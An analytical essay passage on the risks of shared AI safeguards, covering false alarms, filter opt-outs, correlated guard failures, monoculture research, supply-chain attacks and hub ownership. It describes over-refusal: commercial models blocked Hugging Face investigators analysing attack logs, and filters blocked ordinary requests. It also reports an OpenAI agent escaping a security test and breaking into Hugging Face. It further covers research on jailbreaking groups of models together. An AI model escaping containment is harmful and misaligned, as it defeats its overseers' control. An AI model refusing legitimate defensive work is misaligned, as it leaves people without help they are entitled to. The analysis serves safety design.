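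A stronger guard doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the guard for an AI research assistant raised the share of attacks stopped from 53.6% to 62.5%, but also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 3.7% to 5.9%. At those rates, the platform would stop 89 more harmful requests and refuse about 21,700 more harmless ones.

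A second check helps more. Suppose a slower guard rechecks only the 10,940 requests that the first filter flagged. If it keeps 95% of the harmful ones blocked and releases 90% of the harmless ones, the platform blocks about 900 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half the blocks are now correct. Even a guard as slow as GuardReasoner would add less than 9 ms to the average request, because it would check only about 1% of requests. The block counts assume that the two guards' mistakes are unrelated. If both wrongly flag a tenant who writes that she is "dying of cold", her request stays blocked.

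### How false alarms lead to opt-outs

Customers have complained about Azure's filters for years. In *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering*, 9 Spl (2023) wrote that Azure had blocked ordinary survey answers, and asked to opt out. A Microsoft employee replied with the application form. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) found the filters "too strict" and wanted to remove them completely, but Microsoft turned down the application.

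People who can't get approval may turn off whatever checks they can. In a Microsoft forum answer about false alarms, Din (2026) recommended disabling the jailbreak and hidden-instruction checks first. Someone who follows that advice to keep the filter from blocking medical questions also loses protection against attacks.

Some customers want the filters off for safety reasons. Elhanafy (2025) described in a forum post building an agent meant to notice when a user mentioned self-harm and respond properly. Azure's filter interfered even at its loosest ordinary setting, much as guardrails have obstructed security investigators at Hugging Face. Forum posts can't show how common the problem is, since people whose filters work have no reason to post.

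A filter's strictness and its number of users therefore pull against each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict filter catches 95% of harmful requests but annoys customers so much that 30% switch it off. A gentler one catches 80%, and only 5% switch it off. If harmful requests are spread evenly among customers, the strict filter stops

0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%

of them and the gentle one stops

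0.80 × 0.95 = 76%.

To keep customers from turning off a filter, a provider would usually do better to reduce false alarms first, and then tell customers which rule a blocked request broke so that they can adjust that rule alone. If it forbade opt-outs instead, some customers would leave for a platform with no filter.

### Who decides what is harmful

The strongest criticism of central filters is that even a perfectly accurate one enforces an opinion about what people should be able to read and write. On a big cloud platform, that opinion belongs to one company. Critics call this paternalistic because the company makes choices for adults who could make their own.

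Microsoft's definitions support some of the critics' objections. Its medium severity level for violence includes historical references to genocide and the Holocaust, even when the text doesn't endorse or glorify them. The default setting blocks medium-severity content, so it could stop a Holocaust museum's assistant from explaining the museum's subject. The classifiers may be more sensible than the written definition, but the museum can't see how they classify text.

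Language differences make this worse. Microsoft trained and tested its four text filters on eight languages and warns that quality might vary in others. The filters may be less accurate for a tenant who writes to Fernley in Polish than for one who writes in English. François and colleagues found that most filters focus on English, and argue for tools that reflect more cultures and that communities can inspect and change.

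The usual reply is that providers can make defaults adjustable. The museum can raise its threshold for violence, and Google suggests that the maker of a video game might allow more dialogue that sounds dangerous. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can write the whole policy. Companies don't have to accept the provider's judgment permanently, and those with no view of their own still get some protection.

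This reply is good but incomplete. On Azure, only approved customers can turn a filter off completely, and most of them already have a relationship with Microsoft. A small museum can't get the same permission as a large bank. Microsoft could fix this by judging requests for approval on the customer's intended use, not its size. Adjustable policies also give choices to the developer rather than the person using the product. Fernley's tenants never see the settings, and a landlord might want to block questions about tenants' rights.

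If customers could change every rule, a fraudster could also remove any that got in the way. All three platforms therefore keep some rules fixed, the clearest example being the ban on child sexual abuse material. Fixed rules are easiest to justify when the harm falls on someone outside the conversation and almost everyone agrees that it is wrong. Help with biological weapons meets both conditions, but swearing, sex between adults and grim history do not. Providers can set cautious defaults for those topics and let any customer change them.

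## Preventing a shared safeguard from failing everywhere at once

A shared safeguard can suffer a common-cause failure in four ways. Every copy may contain the same flaw, an update may be faulty or malicious, the safeguard may stop running, or it may work as designed but enforce a rule that is wrong for some of the people it covers.

### Four cases

A shared safeguard can have the same flaw in every copy. For example, a malicious file could get past PyTorch's safe loading mode in any version before 2.6. Such a flaw can go unnoticed for years and then become usable everywhere on the day someone publishes it.

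LiteLLM is a popular Python library that passes a program's requests to whichever model provider the developer chooses. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of it on PyPI. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that one version stole login details as soon as someone installed it, even if they never used it. PyPI blocked the package within hours, after a report from FutureSearch (2026). LiteLLM ran a security scanner, Trivy, while preparing its releases, and the attackers had apparently got in through an earlier compromise of that scanner, according to *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026).

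The best-known outage began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update that crashed millions of Windows devices. The update described new kinds of suspicious behaviour for CrowdStrike's software to look for. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash mainly to a mismatch between one part of the system, which worked with 21 inputs, and another, which supplied only 20. As a result, the software tried to read a value that wasn't there. CrowdStrike found that a bug in its checking tool had let the faulty update through. The company trusted the tool and had released four similar updates that spring without trouble.

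CrowdStrike soon withdrew the update, but recovery was slow. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they don't use the faulty file, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains.

In July 2026, a wrong safeguard policy hindered Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in. An autonomous AI agent had got into part of its systems. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reports that OpenAI later admitted the agent was its own and had escaped from a security test. The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to help them reconstruct what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that they first tried commercial models, which blocked the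 requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the work in hours instead of the usual days.

The commercial models were working as intended when they refused to process live attack commands. That rule is sensible for most customers, but it was wrong for people under attack.

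It isn't clear how many companies' rules hindered the investigators. Hugging Face refers to "providers", while Fortune (2026) describes one unnamed model from a leading US company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic. If that is right, the investigators ran into the same company's policy twice, and another commercial provider might have helped them.

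Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. GLM-5.2 was useful here partly because it refuses few requests, which also makes it useful to attackers.

### A hundred safeguards or one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies each build their own safeguard, and each safeguard has a 2% chance of failing in any year. The expected number of failures is

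100 × 0.02 = 2 a year.

Now suppose they all switch to a better, shared safeguard with a 1% chance of failing. The expected number of companies affected is

100 × 0.01 = 1 a year.

Sharing one safeguard halves the average number of failures per year, but in one year out of 100, all hundred companies lose their protection at once. With separate safeguards that fail independently, at least one fails in 87% of years, but ten or more fail in the same year only about once in 29,000 years.

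Fernley should prefer the shared safeguard, because its own risk falls from 2% to 1%. Whether the group as a whole is better off depends on how the total harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. If each failure does the same damage regardless of how many others occur, sharing halves the expected damage. But a hundred simultaneous failures may be much more than a hundred times as bad as one, because the people who could help would have too many to deal with at once.

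Suppose the harm grows with the square of N, the number of companies affected in a year. For separate safeguards, the average of N² is the variance plus the square of the mean, or 1.96 + 4 = 5.96. For the shared safeguard, it is 0.01 × 100² = 100, about 17 times as much. The shared safeguard would have to fail less often than once in about 1,700 years to cause less harm on average.

That requires the shared safeguard to be only about 34 times as reliable as the separate ones, and Google's frameworks cut cross-site scripting flaws by a larger factor. A shared safeguard can therefore be worth having even when simultaneous failures are especially harmful, but only if central experts make it much better.

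The comparison also depends on what an attacker wants. Treat the same percentages as the chance that a filter misses a particular harmful request, and imagine someone who wants help with a biological weapon and tries all 100 products. With separate filters, the chance that at least one misses the request is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With the shared filter, the chance that the request gets through somewhere is 1%, because it gets the same result everywhere. Sharing helps a lot when an attacker needs only one filter to fail, although in practice the attacker can reword the request or download a model with no filter.

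A fraudster who wants to cheat the customers of as many companies as possible would instead prefer the shared filter, because one trick that beats it works on all hundred. Separate filters would require a new trick for each company.

### Why a second layer may add little

A company can guard against a failure in one safeguard by adding another. Suppose Fernley's model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests, and its guard model also misses 10%. If the two fail independently, the share of harmful requests that gets past both is

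0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

But the two may have a weakness in common. Perhaps both learned mainly from English text and tend to miss harmful requests in Polish. If a fifth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, 2% of harmful requests get past both layers for that reason alone. Each layer misses another 8% for reasons of its own, so the total is

0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 2.64%.

More than two and a half times as many harmful requests get through as Fernley would expect if it assumed the layers failed independently. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce the share that gets through only slightly, to 0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 2.05%. Fernley would do better to keep two layers and halve their shared failures, which would reduce it to 0.01 + 0.09² = 1.81%.

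Shared causes of failure matter even more when the layers are good. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests and fail independently, together they let through 0.01%. If a fifth of each layer's failures are shared, they let through about 0.21%, or 21 times as many.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a more general version of this calculation, for AI models that write software and AI models that check it. Applied to Fernley's layers, let a(x) be the chance that the model fails to refuse a harmful request x, and b(x) the chance that the guard misses it. Averaged over all harmful requests, the joint failure rate is

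E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive when the requests that get past one layer also tend to get past the other. In Fernley's case, it is 1.64 percentage points.

Fernley could estimate this without knowing the cause. It would collect harmful requests that the model failed to refuse and count how many the guard also misses. If the guard misses 10% of harmful requests in general but 26% of these, the layers aren't independent.

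Buying the second layer from a different company may not be enough, because both companies may have trained their models on the same public text. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 independently written programs for the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs are hard for everybody.

A different kind of check is more likely to fail independently. A hard spending limit doesn't learn from text, so an unusual phrase can't bypass it. Two layers can even do better than independent ones if the second is strongest where the first is weakest. For example, Fernley could choose a guard that is especially good at Polish. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured whether AI models that build, defend and test software all fail together, though studies of pairs of models suggest they might.

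The same reasoning applies to methods for making the model itself safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven of these methods across seven ways they can fail, and notes that combining methods with identical weaknesses would add no protection.

Guards trained on the same data can also fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for these shared mistakes. If a mistake comes from randomness in training, retraining with a new random seed can help. If the data contains no example of the case, every model may miss it, and more data may fix this.

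Suppose one kind of harmful request makes up one in 10,000 of the examples a developer might collect. A set of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no requests of that kind, and a set of 50,000 has a 0.7% chance. Making safeguards independent can therefore be expensive if experts have to label every example. However, Cohen and colleagues prove a worst-case result about simple yes-or-no classifiers. A guard built on a large language model might recognise a kind of request that its safety data lacked.

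### Research on algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. Most of their work is about hiring, and some of the results don't apply to safeguards.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, both firms may sensibly choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if neither did. When both use it, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes in it, whereas a fresh ranking would give that firm another chance to notice a good candidate. Sharing the algorithm can therefore lead to worse hires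 even if it never breaks down.

The proof depends on the two firms competing for the same people. Companies that filter requests don't compete this way, because a request that Fernley blocks doesn't leave another company with a worse selection. So the theorem doesn't show that sharing a filter makes filtering worse, only that a safeguard can be the best choice for each company but a bad one for all of them together. This can also happen when the harm grows faster than the number of failures.

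Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They address the common worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job, replying that there are only so many jobs and each person can take only one. Once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, so about as many people end up without work as under separate algorithms.

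This reply doesn't work for safeguards, because providers don't have a fixed number of answers that they must give out. If every provider had the rule that blocked Hugging Face's investigators, they could all refuse to help. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit. They cite film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, and leave fields such as medicine to later research. Exclusion is therefore a more serious worry for people whom filters wrongly refuse than for job applicants.

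Some of their other arguments do apply to shared safeguards. They accept that separate algorithms bring in more information, but argue that a shared one could combine them. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a combined algorithm chose the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. A shared filter could likewise combine several guards, which might make it more accurate, but one outage could still disable it for everyone. Their simulations don't include outages or attacks. They also suggest that a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination. Similarly, a researcher who tests one shared filter learns about every product that uses it.

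Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to everyone making the same choice is that it limits experimentation. A group that always picks whichever option has done best so far may give up on a good one after some early bad luck. They prove that, over a long enough period, several groups that learn separately are more likely to find the better of two options than one group that shares everything. This applies quite well to filter settings. If every platform blocked the same things, nobody would find out whether a gentler setting did just as well. Companies would have to publish their results for others to benefit.

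*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports that models with a shared starting point may not make the same mistakes. The paper divides the rate at which all the models in a group failed the same person by the rate expected by chance. By this measure, models trained on the same examples usually failed together more than models trained on different examples from the same source.

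Building on the same base model had mixed effects on how often models failed together. Among models for detecting earrings and necklaces in photographs, those trained from scratch failed together more than those built on CLIP, a general image model. Models also failed together more when developers left the base unchanged and trained only a simple final step than when they fine-tuned the whole model.

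So two guard models with the same base don't necessarily have the same blind spots, and a developer should measure the overlap. These experiments used fairly simple tasks, and nobody was trying to cause mistakes.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) is the study closest to safeguards. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues estimated how many different hostile inputs an attacker would need to get a harmful answer from every model in each of several groups of language models. They then trained the models on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, and later on answers written by Claude Opus.

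| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight varied models | 5.4 inputs | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.3 inputs | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Models were easier to defeat as a group after learning from the same teacher models, and testing each one separately can miss much of this added weakness. In a group of ten small models, the number of inputs needed to defeat 85% of them fell by 15.0%, while the average model's own resistance fell by only 5.3%.

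These results apply directly to the refusals a base model learns, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not test separate guard models or finished products. Their counts also depend on how well they searched for hostile inputs, and some of the decline may be accidental erosion. Still, a training library that gave every user safety examples written by one model might make the resulting models easier to attack together. Having each model write its own examples, as *GR-SAP* suggests, might avoid this.

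### Limiting the damage

The cheapest independent layer for Fernley is probably a hard limit on bookings and spending, though it protects only against dangers someone at Fernley has thought of. Another guard model would cover more, but it costs money, slows each answer and adds false alarms of its own. If two filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and they flag different ones, together they will block 2% of harmless requests.

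Providers can limit the harm from a bad update by sending it to a few customers first. The Stack reports that CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of its main software, and let customers choose which machines got them. It didn't do this for the rapid updates that described new threats. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of machines and waited an hour, it would probably have noticed the crashes and spared the other 99%. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says the company has since added more stages and checks.

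The main drawback of a staged update is delay. If an update blocks a new jailbreak, most customers remain exposed while the provider monitors the first few to receive it. Staged updates are also best at catching faults that people notice. A filter that stops recognising threats in Polish won't crash, and customers may even be pleased that it blocks less. The provider therefore needs to run a fixed set of test requests through the new version at every stage.

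Customers can protect themselves by waiting before they install new package versions. The poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for only a few hours, so a company that always waited three days would have avoided them. Pinning each package to an exact version also helps. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice that repeats LiteLLM's statement, says that users of the official ready-made installation were safe because it pinned its packages. But both habits also delay repairs, and a company that stayed on an old version of PyTorch would still have the flaw in its safe mode.

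Digital signatures might not have stopped this attack, although they would stop a stranger from passing off a fake copy of LiteLLM as the real one. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* cites researchers who found that the malicious code wasn't in the project's public source code. The attackers had added it through the project's own publishing process, and someone who controls that process may be able to sign the result. Comparing each package with the public source code before people installed it would have revealed the difference.

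LiteLLM's team stopped releasing new versions while it looked for other problems. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists fingerprints of the versions the team had checked, and says that a rebuilt release system with isolated environments produced a clean version on 30 March. The repair took six days, and users could get no other fixes during that time. Signing also requires publishers to look after their cryptographic keys, and many publishers on Maven Central did this badly.

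Providers also need rollback, a way to return to the previous version, and it has to work on a machine that has already failed. When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, this protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but those that had crashed couldn't simply download the repair. A safer design keeps the last working version on the customer's machine and returns to it automatically. This takes storage and testing, and an attacker might try to force a machine back to a version with a known flaw. A company can't withdraw or roll back a model whose parameters it has released.

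Someone also has to decide what happens when a safeguard stops responding. The product can keep running without it (failing open) or stop (failing closed). Suppose a safeguard is down for 0.1% of the year, about nine hours, and a product gets a million requests a year, 1,000 of them harmful. If requests arrive evenly, 1,000 come in during the outage, and one of those is harmful. Failing open would let the harmful request reach the model, while failing closed would block it along with 999 harmless ones.

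Failing open looks better on those numbers, but an attacker who can cause the outage will send harmful requests while it lasts. The right choice also depends on what the product can do. Fernley's assistant should probably stop booking plumbers when its guard is unavailable, because a person can make the booking later. But it shouldn't go silent when a tenant smells gas. It could show a fixed message with the emergency number and pass the conversation to a member of staff. Messages like this take some thought to prepare, but little work afterwards.

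A second supplier helps with outages and wrong policies. If Fernley moved to a hosted model, it could keep its own copy of Qwen as a backup. It would have to pay for a machine, test the assistant on both models and practise switching between them. The backup would also need a guard, or Fernley would be unprotected whenever a failure forced it to switch.

Two suppliers can still depend on the same components. Developers use LiteLLM because it makes switching between model providers easy, but the poisoned versions put the login details for all of a customer's providers at risk at once. Two suppliers may also rent machines from the same cloud company. Fernley should find out what the suppliers share before it pays for both.

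Providers could deal with some wrong policies by approving exceptions in advance. For example, a security team might prove its identity before an incident and get access to a model that will analyse attack commands. Checking applicants would take substantial work, because attackers would pretend to be security teams. Small companies might also find it hard to qualify, as they do when they ask Microsoft to turn off a filter. For them, a model they can run themselves may be a more realistic backup.

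### When one company owns the hub

The owner of a shared component can change the rules for everyone who uses it, even if nothing breaks. Much of this power was already concentrated in Hugging Face, which controlled both its hub and several popular libraries. In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase gives that power to a company that also sells chips and publishes its own models.

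Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that users will be able to choose their own cloud and chips, with no need for NVIDIA hardware. He also says NVIDIA is already the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. NVIDIA will therefore set the rules for a site where its own models compete with other people's. If the site began to require safety tests, for example, NVIDIA would have an interest in choosing tests that its models pass.

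There is no evidence that NVIDIA plans anything like this, and the purchase could make shared safeguards better. Huang says NVIDIA can help improve the site's reliability, safety and model evaluation, and a platform that has just suffered a break-in could use the money and engineers. One owner can also act quickly, and a correct decision to scan every file or remove a dangerous model would protect millions of people.

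Huang's promises are statements of intent in a company announcement, so outsiders cannot enforce them and a later chief executive could change them. NVIDIA could strengthen them by publishing rules for removing models, giving notice before it changes a default and letting an outside body hear appeals. These steps would slow some decisions, so they would need an exception for emergencies.

Some parts of Hugging Face would be easier to replace than others. Anyone can copy an open-source library such as TRL and continue it under another name, though they would have to find people to maintain it. The safetensors format depends even less on Hugging Face because it now belongs to a foundation. The hub is much harder to replace because its value comes from the millions of people who already publish and download there.

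A backup would need to hold only roughly 45,000 models to cover nearly all current use, because downloads are so concentrated. A group of universities or companies could keep one. They would have to pay for storage, respect each model's licence and repeat the hub's checks for malicious files, since without those checks the backup would be less safe than the original.

The backup would be most useful if the hub's owner, by choice or under government pressure, stopped offering models that people depended on. Hugging Face's investigators relied on a Chinese model when commercial ones blocked their work on an attack. Huang has promised to keep hosting models from every builder, but a company that could face a similar attack would be wise to download a model in advance.
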